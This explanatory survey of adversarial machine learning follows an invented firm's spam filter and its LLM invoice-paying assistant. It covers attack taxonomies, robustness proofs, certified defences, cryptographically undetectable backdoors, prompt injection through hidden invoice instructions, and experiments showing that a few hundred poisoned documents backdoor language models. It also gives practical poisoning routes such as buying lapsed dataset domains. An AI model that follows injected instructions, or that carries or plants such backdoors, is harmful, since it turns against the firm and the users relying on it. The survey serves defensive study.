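# Securing machine-learning systems across their life cycle, and how much autonomy to give them

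## Machine-learning systems, their life cycle and their attackers

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, malware scanners, translation services and chatbots all work this way. These systems can fail by accident, and attackers can also make them fail, often by methods that do not work on ordinary programs. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning, and it is about twenty years old. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first attacks on training data to 2006, against a system for recognising computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. They also counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July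 2024.

A machine-learning component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from data. In a finished product, it is usually surrounded by ordinary code, such as login pages, databases and payment software. One example is an invented firm whose mail system has two such components. The first is a spam filter, which the firm retrains every week on messages its staff have reported. The second is an assistant built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can follow instructions in plain language. The assistant reads incoming mail and can pay invoices. The filter's setup is fairly realistic. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) assumes an organisation that trains one filter on everybody's mail and retrains it about once a week.

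### Behaviour that comes from data

SpamBayes, the filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked, is simple enough to follow by hand. It starts from messages that carry a label, spam or legitimate, and it counts. For each word *w* it finds the share *s* of spam messages that contain the word and the share *h* of legitimate messages that contain it. The word's raw score is then

score(*w*) = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

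so that a word near 1 is typical of spam and a word near 0 is typical of honest mail. The program pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as unsure in between.

Suppose the firm has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "tender" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 40 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, and letters about tenders get through. Then 100 more spam messages arrive, all containing "tender", and the staff report them. At the next retraining, 110 of 1,100 spam messages contain the word, so its score rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or about 0.71, and genuine tenders start to look suspicious. An engineer who reads the code will find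 it correct and unchanged, because the problem lies in the counts, which accurately record the mail that came in.

Here the engineer can look up "tender" and see the number. Modern models are harder to inspect. A neural network stores what it has learned as millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which rarely correspond individually to anything a person could name. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights for planted faults the way they can often audit open-source code.

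Models are hard to repair for the same reason. A programmer who finds a bug can patch the code, whereas someone who finds that a model has learned the wrong thing must usually change the data and train again. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a legal demand to delete a person's data. The data have already shaped the model, so fully deleting them means retraining from scratch without them, which is expensive and often infeasible. Less expensive methods adjust the weights to cancel the influence of particular records, but they give weaker guarantees, and Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that later extracted supposedly erased material. The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and put ordinary code around it, such as a rule that no payment above a set sum goes out without a signature. Such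 a rule limits the damage from a bad output but does not correct the fault in the model.

*Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, compared the harms of attacks on machine learning with a standard list of harms from ordinary software weaknesses and found that the same categories covered both: altered data, hidden activity, denied service and leaked secrets. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) compared the targets and found that attackers of ordinary software go for network endpoints, operating-system flaws and passwords, while attackers of machine learning go for the supply of training data, the learned weights and the inputs to the running model. The firm has to worry about both kinds of attack, since a stolen password gives access to the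 mail system even if the filter is sound.

### From design to retirement

The stages of a system's life cycle are design, training, deployment, updating and retirement. During design, the firm decides what the filter is for, where its examples will come from and whose code or model to build on. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples. Engineers hold back some examples to test the result. After deployment, the model produces outputs from new inputs, normally with its weights fixed. McGraw and colleagues divided the same process into nine components, from "raw data in the world" to the outputs, and identified risks for each. They concluded that data matter more to security than any other part.

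Updating a system means training it again, this time on data that outsiders have had a chance to shape. The firm retrains its filter every week. Some systems learn continuously, and McGraw and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can nudge such a system in the wrong direction through its everyday inputs. Even after a model is retired, it still contains traces of its training data. An old copy of the filter on a discarded disk, for example, lists the words that the firm's correspondents used and how often they used them.

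The assistant has a longer history, most of it outside the firm. Its makers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a vast quantity of text, largely from the internet. They then train it further on a small set of good answers. After that, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the makers adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Vassilev and colleagues take this sequence from InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. They stress that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. By connecting such a model to its mailbox, the firm takes on the consequences of other organisations' choices, most of which it cannot inspect.

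The assistant also has a weakness that the filter does not. A language model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel. The firm writes "summarise new mail and pay approved invoices", a stranger's email follows, and nothing reliably marks where the instructions end and the email begins. An attacker can therefore try to control the assistant by hiding instructions in a message, which is called prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues liken it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website passes what a visitor typed into a form to its database as a command. Prompt injection can make a plain chatbot produce bad text, but the firm's assistant is an agent, a model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, so it may also transfer money.

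### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They treat predictive systems, such as the filter, separately from generative ones, such as the assistant. They use essentially two stages, training and deployment, as does most of the research. For a system like the firm's, it helps to separate out the stages before and after these two.

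| Stage | What the attacker touches | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Ready-made models and code from third parties | A model that already contains a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) |
| Training | Examples, or the labels on them | Poisoning: corrupting the data from which the model learns |
| Deployment | Inputs, documents the model reads, answers to queries | Evasion (altering an input so that the model gets it wrong); prompt injection; extraction of data |
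| Updating | User reports and other fresh data | Poisoning a little at a time, over several rounds |
| Retirement | Leftover copies of the model and its data | Recovery of private data |

Each row has an example at the firm. A supplier could hand over a tampered base model. Someone could buy lapsed web domains that appear in a public list of training pages and put new text on them before the assistant's makers download the pages. Once the system is running, a spammer can pad an advertisement with words common in honest business letters, and a fraudster can send an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay it. Because the filter is retrained weekly, anyone who can send mail to the firm can influence the next week's version.

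Attackers have four kinds of goal. An availability attack denies other people timely use of the system. An integrity attack makes the system produce what the attacker wants, such as payment of a false invoice. A privacy attack targets the training data, the weights or any confidential material the model can read, for example by getting an assistant to forward the firm's letters to an outsider. In misuse, which applies only to generative systems, the attacker, often the user, tries to get round the owner's restrictions on the model's output. Older papers use some of these words differently. Nelson and colleagues, for example, call it an availability violation when a filter blocks good mail and an integrity violation when it lets spam through.

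An attacker's capabilities depend on what they can access. They may have access to the training data, the labels, the model itself, the source code or the inputs, or they may only be able to submit queries and see the answers. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add control over resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model will later read. This control is very easy to get, since anyone who knows the firm's email address can send it such a document.

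An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model's training data, design and settings, to black-box, where the attacker has little more access than an ordinary user. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Black-box attacks are the most practical, but researchers study white-box attacks because they show how a system holds up in the worst case. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target, belong at the white-box end.

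A threat model states an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Nelson and colleagues supply one that fits the firm well. A dishonest contractor wants to stop the firm from seeing rival bids. The contractor can guess the words those bids will contain, such as the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. It can write the body of an email but cannot set the headers freely, and everything it sends will enter the training data labelled as spam. Changing one of these assumptions changes the problem. For example, an attacker who could get messages into the training data as legitimate mail might teach the filter to let advertisements through. A claim that a system is secure is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the attacker.

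The attacker doesn't have to be an expert either. Winder and colleagues recount that when the blogging site Tumblr began using machine learning to flag adult images in December 2018, some users evaded the flagging by adding innocuous material to their posts.

### Performance, robustness, autonomy and trust

Performance is how well a system does its task when nobody is attacking it. Robustness is how well it keeps working as intended when someone tries to make it fail. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk-management framework now under revision, defines robustness more broadly, as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", which includes accidents and unexpected uses as well as attacks. A system can be robust to unexpected uses but not to attacks. For example, a filter that copes with new slang and unfamiliar customers may still fail against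 a sender who has studied it.

For systems that sort inputs into classes, the usual measure of performance is accuracy, the share of inputs they classify correctly. Robust accuracy is the share they still classify correctly after an attacker has altered the inputs within a stated limit. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems tuned for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, and that systems tuned for robustness may lose accuracy and treat groups less fairly. This could happen in the spam filter. Words such as "regards" and "attached" are evidence of legitimate email, but any spammer can type them. A filter that ignored them would be harder to fool but would make more mistakes when no one was attacking it.

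Even so, a system can sometimes become more robust without getting worse in other ways. Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient when it cannot be improved on one count without getting worse on another, and many real systems fall short of that. A badly built filter, for example, can become both more accurate and harder to fool. The firm has to choose only at the frontier, where systems are Pareto-efficient, and Vassilev and colleagues regard the full shape of that frontier as an open research problem.

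Autonomy is the range of actions a system may take without a person's approval. The firm could restrict its assistant to drafting replies, let it pay known suppliers up to a limit, or let it make any payment. Each increase in autonomy saves work but also increases the damage a successful attack can do. Reducing autonomy is therefore a defence that does not depend on the model's robustness, though it takes staff time and causes delay. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar recommendation for models that handle untrusted material, which is to assume that prompt injection can succeed and design the rest of the system accordingly.

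Approval helps only if the person approving pays attention to the right things. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use "misuse" for relying on automation more than its reliability warrants and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. (NIST uses "misuse" differently, to mean getting around the owner's restrictions.) A clerk who rechecks every sum by hand gains nothing from the assistant, and a clerk who clicks "approve" without looking provides no check on it.

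An attacker makes it harder to calibrate reliance on a system. Say the assistant handles 999 invoices in 1,000 correctly. If the errors fall at random, a quick glance at each payment may be enough. But a fraudster can choose which invoice the assistant gets wrong, and can choose a large one. The clerk can therefore rely on the assistant as much as its performance justifies but far more than its robustness does, and sees only the performance from day to day.

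### Kinds of evidence

Claims about the security of machine-learning systems rest on very different kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof is certain only within its assumptions, so a guarantee against small changes to the pixels of an image does not cover a forged invoice. Cryptographers can often prove their methods secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that some of the existing proofs set limits on what defences can achieve.

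In a controlled experiment, researchers attack their own system and vary one thing at a time. They commonly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A successful attack shows that the weakness is real under those conditions, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because a better attacker might succeed. According to Vassilev and colleagues, new defences often look very powerful but quickly fail against attacks that their inventors had not foreseen, and results from different papers routinely cannot be compared because their assumptions differ. An experiment that uses adaptive attacks, tailored to the new defence, deserves more weight than one that replays old attacks against it.

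Finding out whether a clerk notices a false invoice requires studies of people. These studies can measure attention and reliance directly, but participants who know they are being watched may behave better than they would after months in a dull job.

Recorded attacks show what has happened outside the laboratory, but they cannot show how often attacks happen, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed or unreported. The record is also smaller than the research literature. Of the 93 threats that Foundjem and colleagues collected, 55 came from research papers, 26 from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and 12 from the AI Incident Database. A language model did the extraction, so the details need some caution. Surveys of organisations fill part of the gap by collecting firms' accounts of what they have suffered and what they do about it, but these cover only what respondents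 know and are willing to admit. Standards and laws record what a committee or legislature decided to require, but only the other kinds of evidence can show whether a required measure stops an attacker.

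## What has been proved about robustness

A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but only if that kind is defined exactly. A "small change" to a list of numbers can be defined exactly, so most theorems in this field concern programs that classify lists of numbers, usually the pixels of an image.

### Adversarial risk

During training, a learning algorithm measures a model's mistakes with a loss, a number that is low when the output fits the correct label and high when it does not. The usual aim is a low average loss on new inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, add an attacker to that aim. The quantity to keep low is then the adversarial risk:

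adversarial risk = average over (*x*, *y*) of [ largest loss(*x* + *δ*, *y*) for any *δ* in *Δ* ]

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, *δ* a change to the input and *Δ* the set of all changes the attacker may make. For each input, the attacker picks the change in *Δ* that gives the highest loss. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, adversarial risk is 1 minus robust accuracy.

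Much depends on *Δ*, which most papers define by one of two limits. Either each number in the input may change by at most *ε*, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed a set value. Tsipras and colleagues point out that the right choice depends on the application.

A linear model is enough to explain why tiny changes can matter. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class according to whether the total is above or below zero. An attacker who wants a higher total raises every input with a positive weight by *ε* and lowers every input with a negative weight by *ε*. The total then shifts by

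*ε* × (sum of the absolute weights)

A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 brightness values, each from 0 to 1. If the average absolute weight is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.01, the total shifts by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1, or 10, although each pixel contributes only 0.001 on average. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1, they typically shift the total by about 0.1, a hundredth as much. A tester who checks the model with random noise could easily conclude that it is stable.

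### Accuracy against robustness

The standard way to reduce adversarial risk is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the worst permitted change to each example and trains the model on the altered version. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat, and researchers have disagreed about whether the drop is avoidable.

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which high accuracy and robustness conflict. Each example has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, which are noisy numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean only 0.03 on the label's side of zero. Each weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting the label. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations from zero, so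 the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can move every number by 0.06 can make the weak features lean 0.03 the wrong way, and their average then gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always close to +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

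A cleverer classifier cannot have both advantages. If the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's ordinary error is at most *e*, the theorem is that

robust accuracy ≤ *e* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95 and an error of 1%, robust accuracy is at most 0.01 × 19, or 19%, because the classifier cannot tell an attack from certain ordinary cases. An attack makes the weak features point to the wrong answer, while the strong feature is still right 95% of the time. In 5% of ordinary cases the features conflict in the same way, but the weak ones are right. A classifier that follows the strong feature in such conflicts withstands the attack but gets those ordinary cases wrong. Since its total error is 1%, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. With 4% error, the limit rises to 76%. More data would not help, because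 the theorem covers every possible classifier for this task.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a classifier can need far more training examples to resist an attacker than to classify unaltered inputs accurately. They studied two round clouds of points in *d* dimensions, one per label, far enough apart that a classifier built from a single example makes at most 1% errors. Doing as well against an attacker who can move every coordinate by a fixed small amount requires a number of examples that grows almost in proportion to √*d*, whatever the learning algorithm. When *d* is 10,000, that is roughly 100 times as many examples, leaving constants aside. The extra data is unnecessary if every coordinate is either +1 or −1, much like the pixels in black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, because the classifier can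 remove any small change by rounding each number before using it.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that real images are unlike the data in Tsipras and colleagues' task. They measured how close images from different classes came to each other in four standard collections. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, every pair of training images from different classes differed by at least 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Experiments usually let attackers change each value by at most 0.031.

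They then proved that if all classes lie at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is always right, even after changes of up to *r*. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class, and if an attacker alters a picture of a dog by less than *r*, it is still closer to the dogs than to any other class. For CIFAR-10, *r* would be 0.106, more than three times the size of the usual attack. The theorem does not apply to the artificial task, because the classes there overlap. Both theorems are correct, but people still disagree about which kind of data they actually have.

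Yang and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their case. They measured samples of images, not every possible image, and had to set aside a few duplicated or very noisy images in two of the collections. Their nearest-class rule also requires knowing where every image in each class lies, including images nobody has taken yet. They use the rule to prove that a good classifier exists, but the proof doesn't give a way to train one, and the networks they did train still lost accuracy.

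Separation looks doubtful for the invented firm's mail, because a genuine invoice and a forged one may differ only in the account number. Words such as "regards" and "attached" behave much like the weak features in the artificial task. So the firm should probably expect to give up some accuracy for robustness, even if a photograph classifier does not have to.

The argument continues. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) mentions another explanation, from Nakkiran, in which accuracy drops because the models are too simple to be both robust and accurate. If so, larger models would help. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a less hopeful theorem about a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. This version learns to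 classify points from examples in its input. Outside one special case, adversarial training lowers its ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. But the data are again clouds of points, which are very different from the sentences that language models process.

### A guarantee for altered inputs

None of these theorems tells a user whether a particular answer is safe. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, have a method that does. It starts with any image classifier. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise of standard deviation *σ* to every pixel of every copy, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most frequent class as the answer. Suppose that class comes up with probability *p*₁ and no other class with a probability above *p*₂. Then the answer stays the same for every change to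 the image of length less than

*R* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01, the radius *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The attacker of the linear model changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, which is a change of length 1, so this guarantee would cover it.

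The method works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, all the copies that get a different answer lie on the side towards which the cloud moves. Even then, a move of 1.16, or 2.33 standard deviations, lowers the leading class's share of the copies from 99% to 50%. The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks far too large to analyse. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the same information cannot guarantee a larger radius.

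Nobody can calculate *p*₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image and left a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. Noise also hides detail, and more noise buys a larger radius at the price of accuracy. They measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Length of the change | Correct and guaranteed | Correct without an attack |
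|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps out of 255. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can easily produce a larger change, though a person would hardly notice. The method also guarantees only that the answer will not change, so if the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, it can certify that mistake just as firmly as a correct answer.

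### A guarantee for poisoned training data

Smoothing protects a finished model, while *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) protects against tampering with the training data. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of several separate groups, based only on the example's content. One model learns from each group, and all the models vote on every new input. An attacker who adds or removes one example can therefore influence only one model, and so only one vote.

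Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "dog", 11 for "cat" and 9 for other classes. Each time an attacker makes a "dog" model vote "cat", the lead shrinks by two. After nine such switches "dog" still wins by 21 to 20, but a tenth would reverse the result. Adding or removing any nine training examples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever the examples contain. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the original and adds a new version.

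The drawback is that each model learns from less data. With 50 models and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee half of the test images against nine additions or removals, but the vote was right on only 70% of images when there was no attack. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56%, and half of the images were safe against only five changes. The individual models had become so poor that the vote was rarely won by a wide margin. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, 1,200 models kept 96% accuracy, and half of the images were safe against 448 changes to the 60,000 training examples.

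Stronger guarantees are possible if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then train on all the images without their labels, and use only the labels from its own group. With this method, the predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood 392 false labels, at 89% accuracy.

These numbers are small for the firm's spam filter. In the earlier example, 100 hostile messages were enough to make the word "tender" suspicious. With 50 models, the guarantee covers at most 25 messages, and an attacker who sends 100 can reach every group. Hostile messages also accumulate from one weekly retraining to the next unless the firm discards old mail.

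Better methods of the same sort may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an unproved upper limit on the poisoning that any defence can tolerate. It shows that, if the limit is right, voting comes within a constant factor of it, provided the voting models use their data as efficiently as possible. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not have worked on a model trained on clean data.

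### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A firm can hold such a vote only if it trains its own models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked what a dishonest supplier could hide in a model it trains for someone else. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that decides on loans. The program is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the program approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

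Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that such backdoors exist in two settings, which differ in what the buyer can examine.

A supplier can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model from a buyer who can only submit inputs and see the answers. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tampered model changes its answer when the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like the original. To find even one input on which the two models differ, the buyer would have to forge a signature. Someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor still cannot make a new one. The proof relies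 on a modest assumption. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it is enough that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A buyer who can read the model's code might notice the signature check. But for certain simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor from a buyer who has all the weights and the training data. These networks begin with a layer of random numbers that training never changes. The supplier follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. For one type of network, the problem involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for another it involves finding a planted cluster of connections in a random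 network. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but much of cryptography relies on similar unproved assumptions.

This limits what a robustness test can establish. Suppose a training method makes classifiers perfectly robust. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, a supplier can deliver a model that passes every efficient test a robust one would pass, even though every input to it has an adversarial example. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it changes how the buyer runs the model instead of relying on inspection.

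It is less clear how far the result extends to modern systems. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the construction that survives full inspection works only for single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and the weights of a large trained model follow no known formula. Other researchers have extended it to language models with a technique for scrambling programs so that nobody can understand them, but this technique is still impractical. The theorem therefore does not show that today's language models contain such backdoors or that anyone could plant one, but it does rule out a general method for certifying any delivered model as clean.

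*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an outsider who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. Suppose an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, using 500 examples that differ from honest data only in their labels. A defender with 500 labelled examples of the same kind can then recover the rule by running the same training process. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights). The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, and neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

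However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko concedes that access to the weights does not supply them. These examples usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an attack afterwards. The theorem also doesn't cover a supplier who sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers.

A buyer who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Training the model further is not reliable, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive it. The buyer can also supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed method. Producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and this approach suits a supplier who provides only computing power, not one who also designs the method. Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed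 adding noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the buyer knows how large the attacker's changes can be, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can build a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found that the buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without inspecting the model. The buyer never gives the model the suspicious input. Suppose the correct answer to a question *x* is always 3 × *x*, and the model is right on nearly all inputs but wrong on a secret few. To find the answer for 7, the buyer picks a random number, say 58, asks the model about 65 and 58, and subtracts 174 from 195 to get 21. The attacker cannot predict which questions the buyer will ask, and the buyer can repeat the process with other random numbers. This works only if the correct answers follow a rule that links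 one input to others. Multiplication by 3 follows such a rule, but it is hard to see what rule would link the correct decision on one loan application to the correct decisions on random others.

### Language models and agents

The assumptions of most of these theorems do not hold for the firm's assistant. A fraudster who wants to control it writes a whole email instead of making a small change to somebody else's. Adversarial risk can still be defined by letting *Δ* contain every possible email, but the definition is no longer useful, because an attacker who may change everything can turn an honest invoice into a forged one, which changes the correct answer. A useful limit would have to permit every change of wording that leaves the right action the same, and nobody can express that as a distance.

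Some of the methods partly carry over to text. Levine and Feizi describe their earlier technique, which blanks out random pixels instead of adding noise. On ImageNet, it guarantees a typical image against arbitrary changes to 16 pixels. One could blank out words in the same way, but a guarantee against a few altered words is of little use when the attacker has written the whole text.

Voting among models could protect a narrow decision, such as whether an invoice is genuine, from poisoned training data, but it would not stop prompt injection, because all the models would read the same hostile email and could all follow its instructions. Votes on free text are also hard to count, since 50 models would rarely write the same reply.

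Averages are also a problem because an attacker can choose which inputs to use. If a guarantee covers half of the test images, nothing has been proved about the other half. The proofs that apply to agents mostly concern the ordinary code around the model. One example is information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and blocks actions that the labels do not permit.

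## Experiments on attacks during training

A poisoning attack starts with whatever training data an outsider can reach. For the firm's spam filter, that includes every message a stranger sends. The assistant's first training stage, called pretraining, uses text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The later stages, called post-training, use much smaller datasets that companies usually keep private, though some may come from outside contractors.

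Training lowers a model's loss on whatever examples it is given, including an attacker's. An attacker who wants to cause general damage can supply examples that contradict the legitimate ones, such as business letters labelled as spam. To plant a backdoor, the attacker supplies examples in which a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters, always appears with the chosen behaviour. The model can lower its loss by learning this link, and legitimate examples provide no evidence against it if they never contain the trigger.

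The firm's simple filter shows how much honest data dilutes each kind of attack. In the earlier example, 100 hostile messages raised the score of "tender" from 0.2 to about 0.71. With ten times as much honest mail, the same 100 messages would raise it only to about 0.33. But if the attacker uses a nonsense word that no legitimate message contains, the word's share *h* is 0, so its raw score, *s* / (*s* + *h*), is 1 however much mail the firm has. SpamBayes discounts words that have appeared only a few times, so the attacker still needs a certain number of messages, but that number does not grow with the mailbox. Neural networks learn differently, but experiments on language models have found something similar.

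### Early experiments

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier trained on only 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. They calculated which falsely labelled image would do the most damage if added to the training data. Adding that single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. An owner who tested the classifier would notice an increase that large.

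A backdoor is harder to notice. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network to recognise American traffic signs, and added mislabelled pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them to the training data. The trained network misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary signs hardly changed.

Both experiments gave the attacker direct access to the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get such access to collections too large to check by hand. Many image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain on the list can therefore replace its pictures.

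"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets that list images by web address, and checked which of the domains were for sale in 2022. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought enough domains to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. For LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the larger ones, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by altering that share of a dataset, but their attackers could also change the captions, which the buyer of a domain cannot do.

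Wikipedia is vulnerable in another way. Volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average, but Wikipedia saves articles in a predictable order when it makes the official copies that developers download. An attacker can therefore work out, to the minute, when an article will be saved and edit it just before. The bad text stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the website right afterwards.

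### A near-constant number of documents

These experiments don't show how much poisoned data it takes to attack a language model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, and the simplest, which makes a model produce gibberish, needed only 0.001%. Larger models are usually trained on more data, and even a small percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text. This suggested that larger models would be harder to poison.

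The largest experiment on the question suggests the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently. To separate the effects of model size and data size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

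Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally. To test this, Souly and colleagues gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for nonsense, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

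The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with either 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The control text, which the models wrote without the trigger, stayed coherent, so the poison had not simply damaged the models.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data, so one can work out how many documents the other models would have needed if success depended on that percentage:

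| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents at a constant 0.0035% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 833 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2,917 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 5,417 | 0.00016% |

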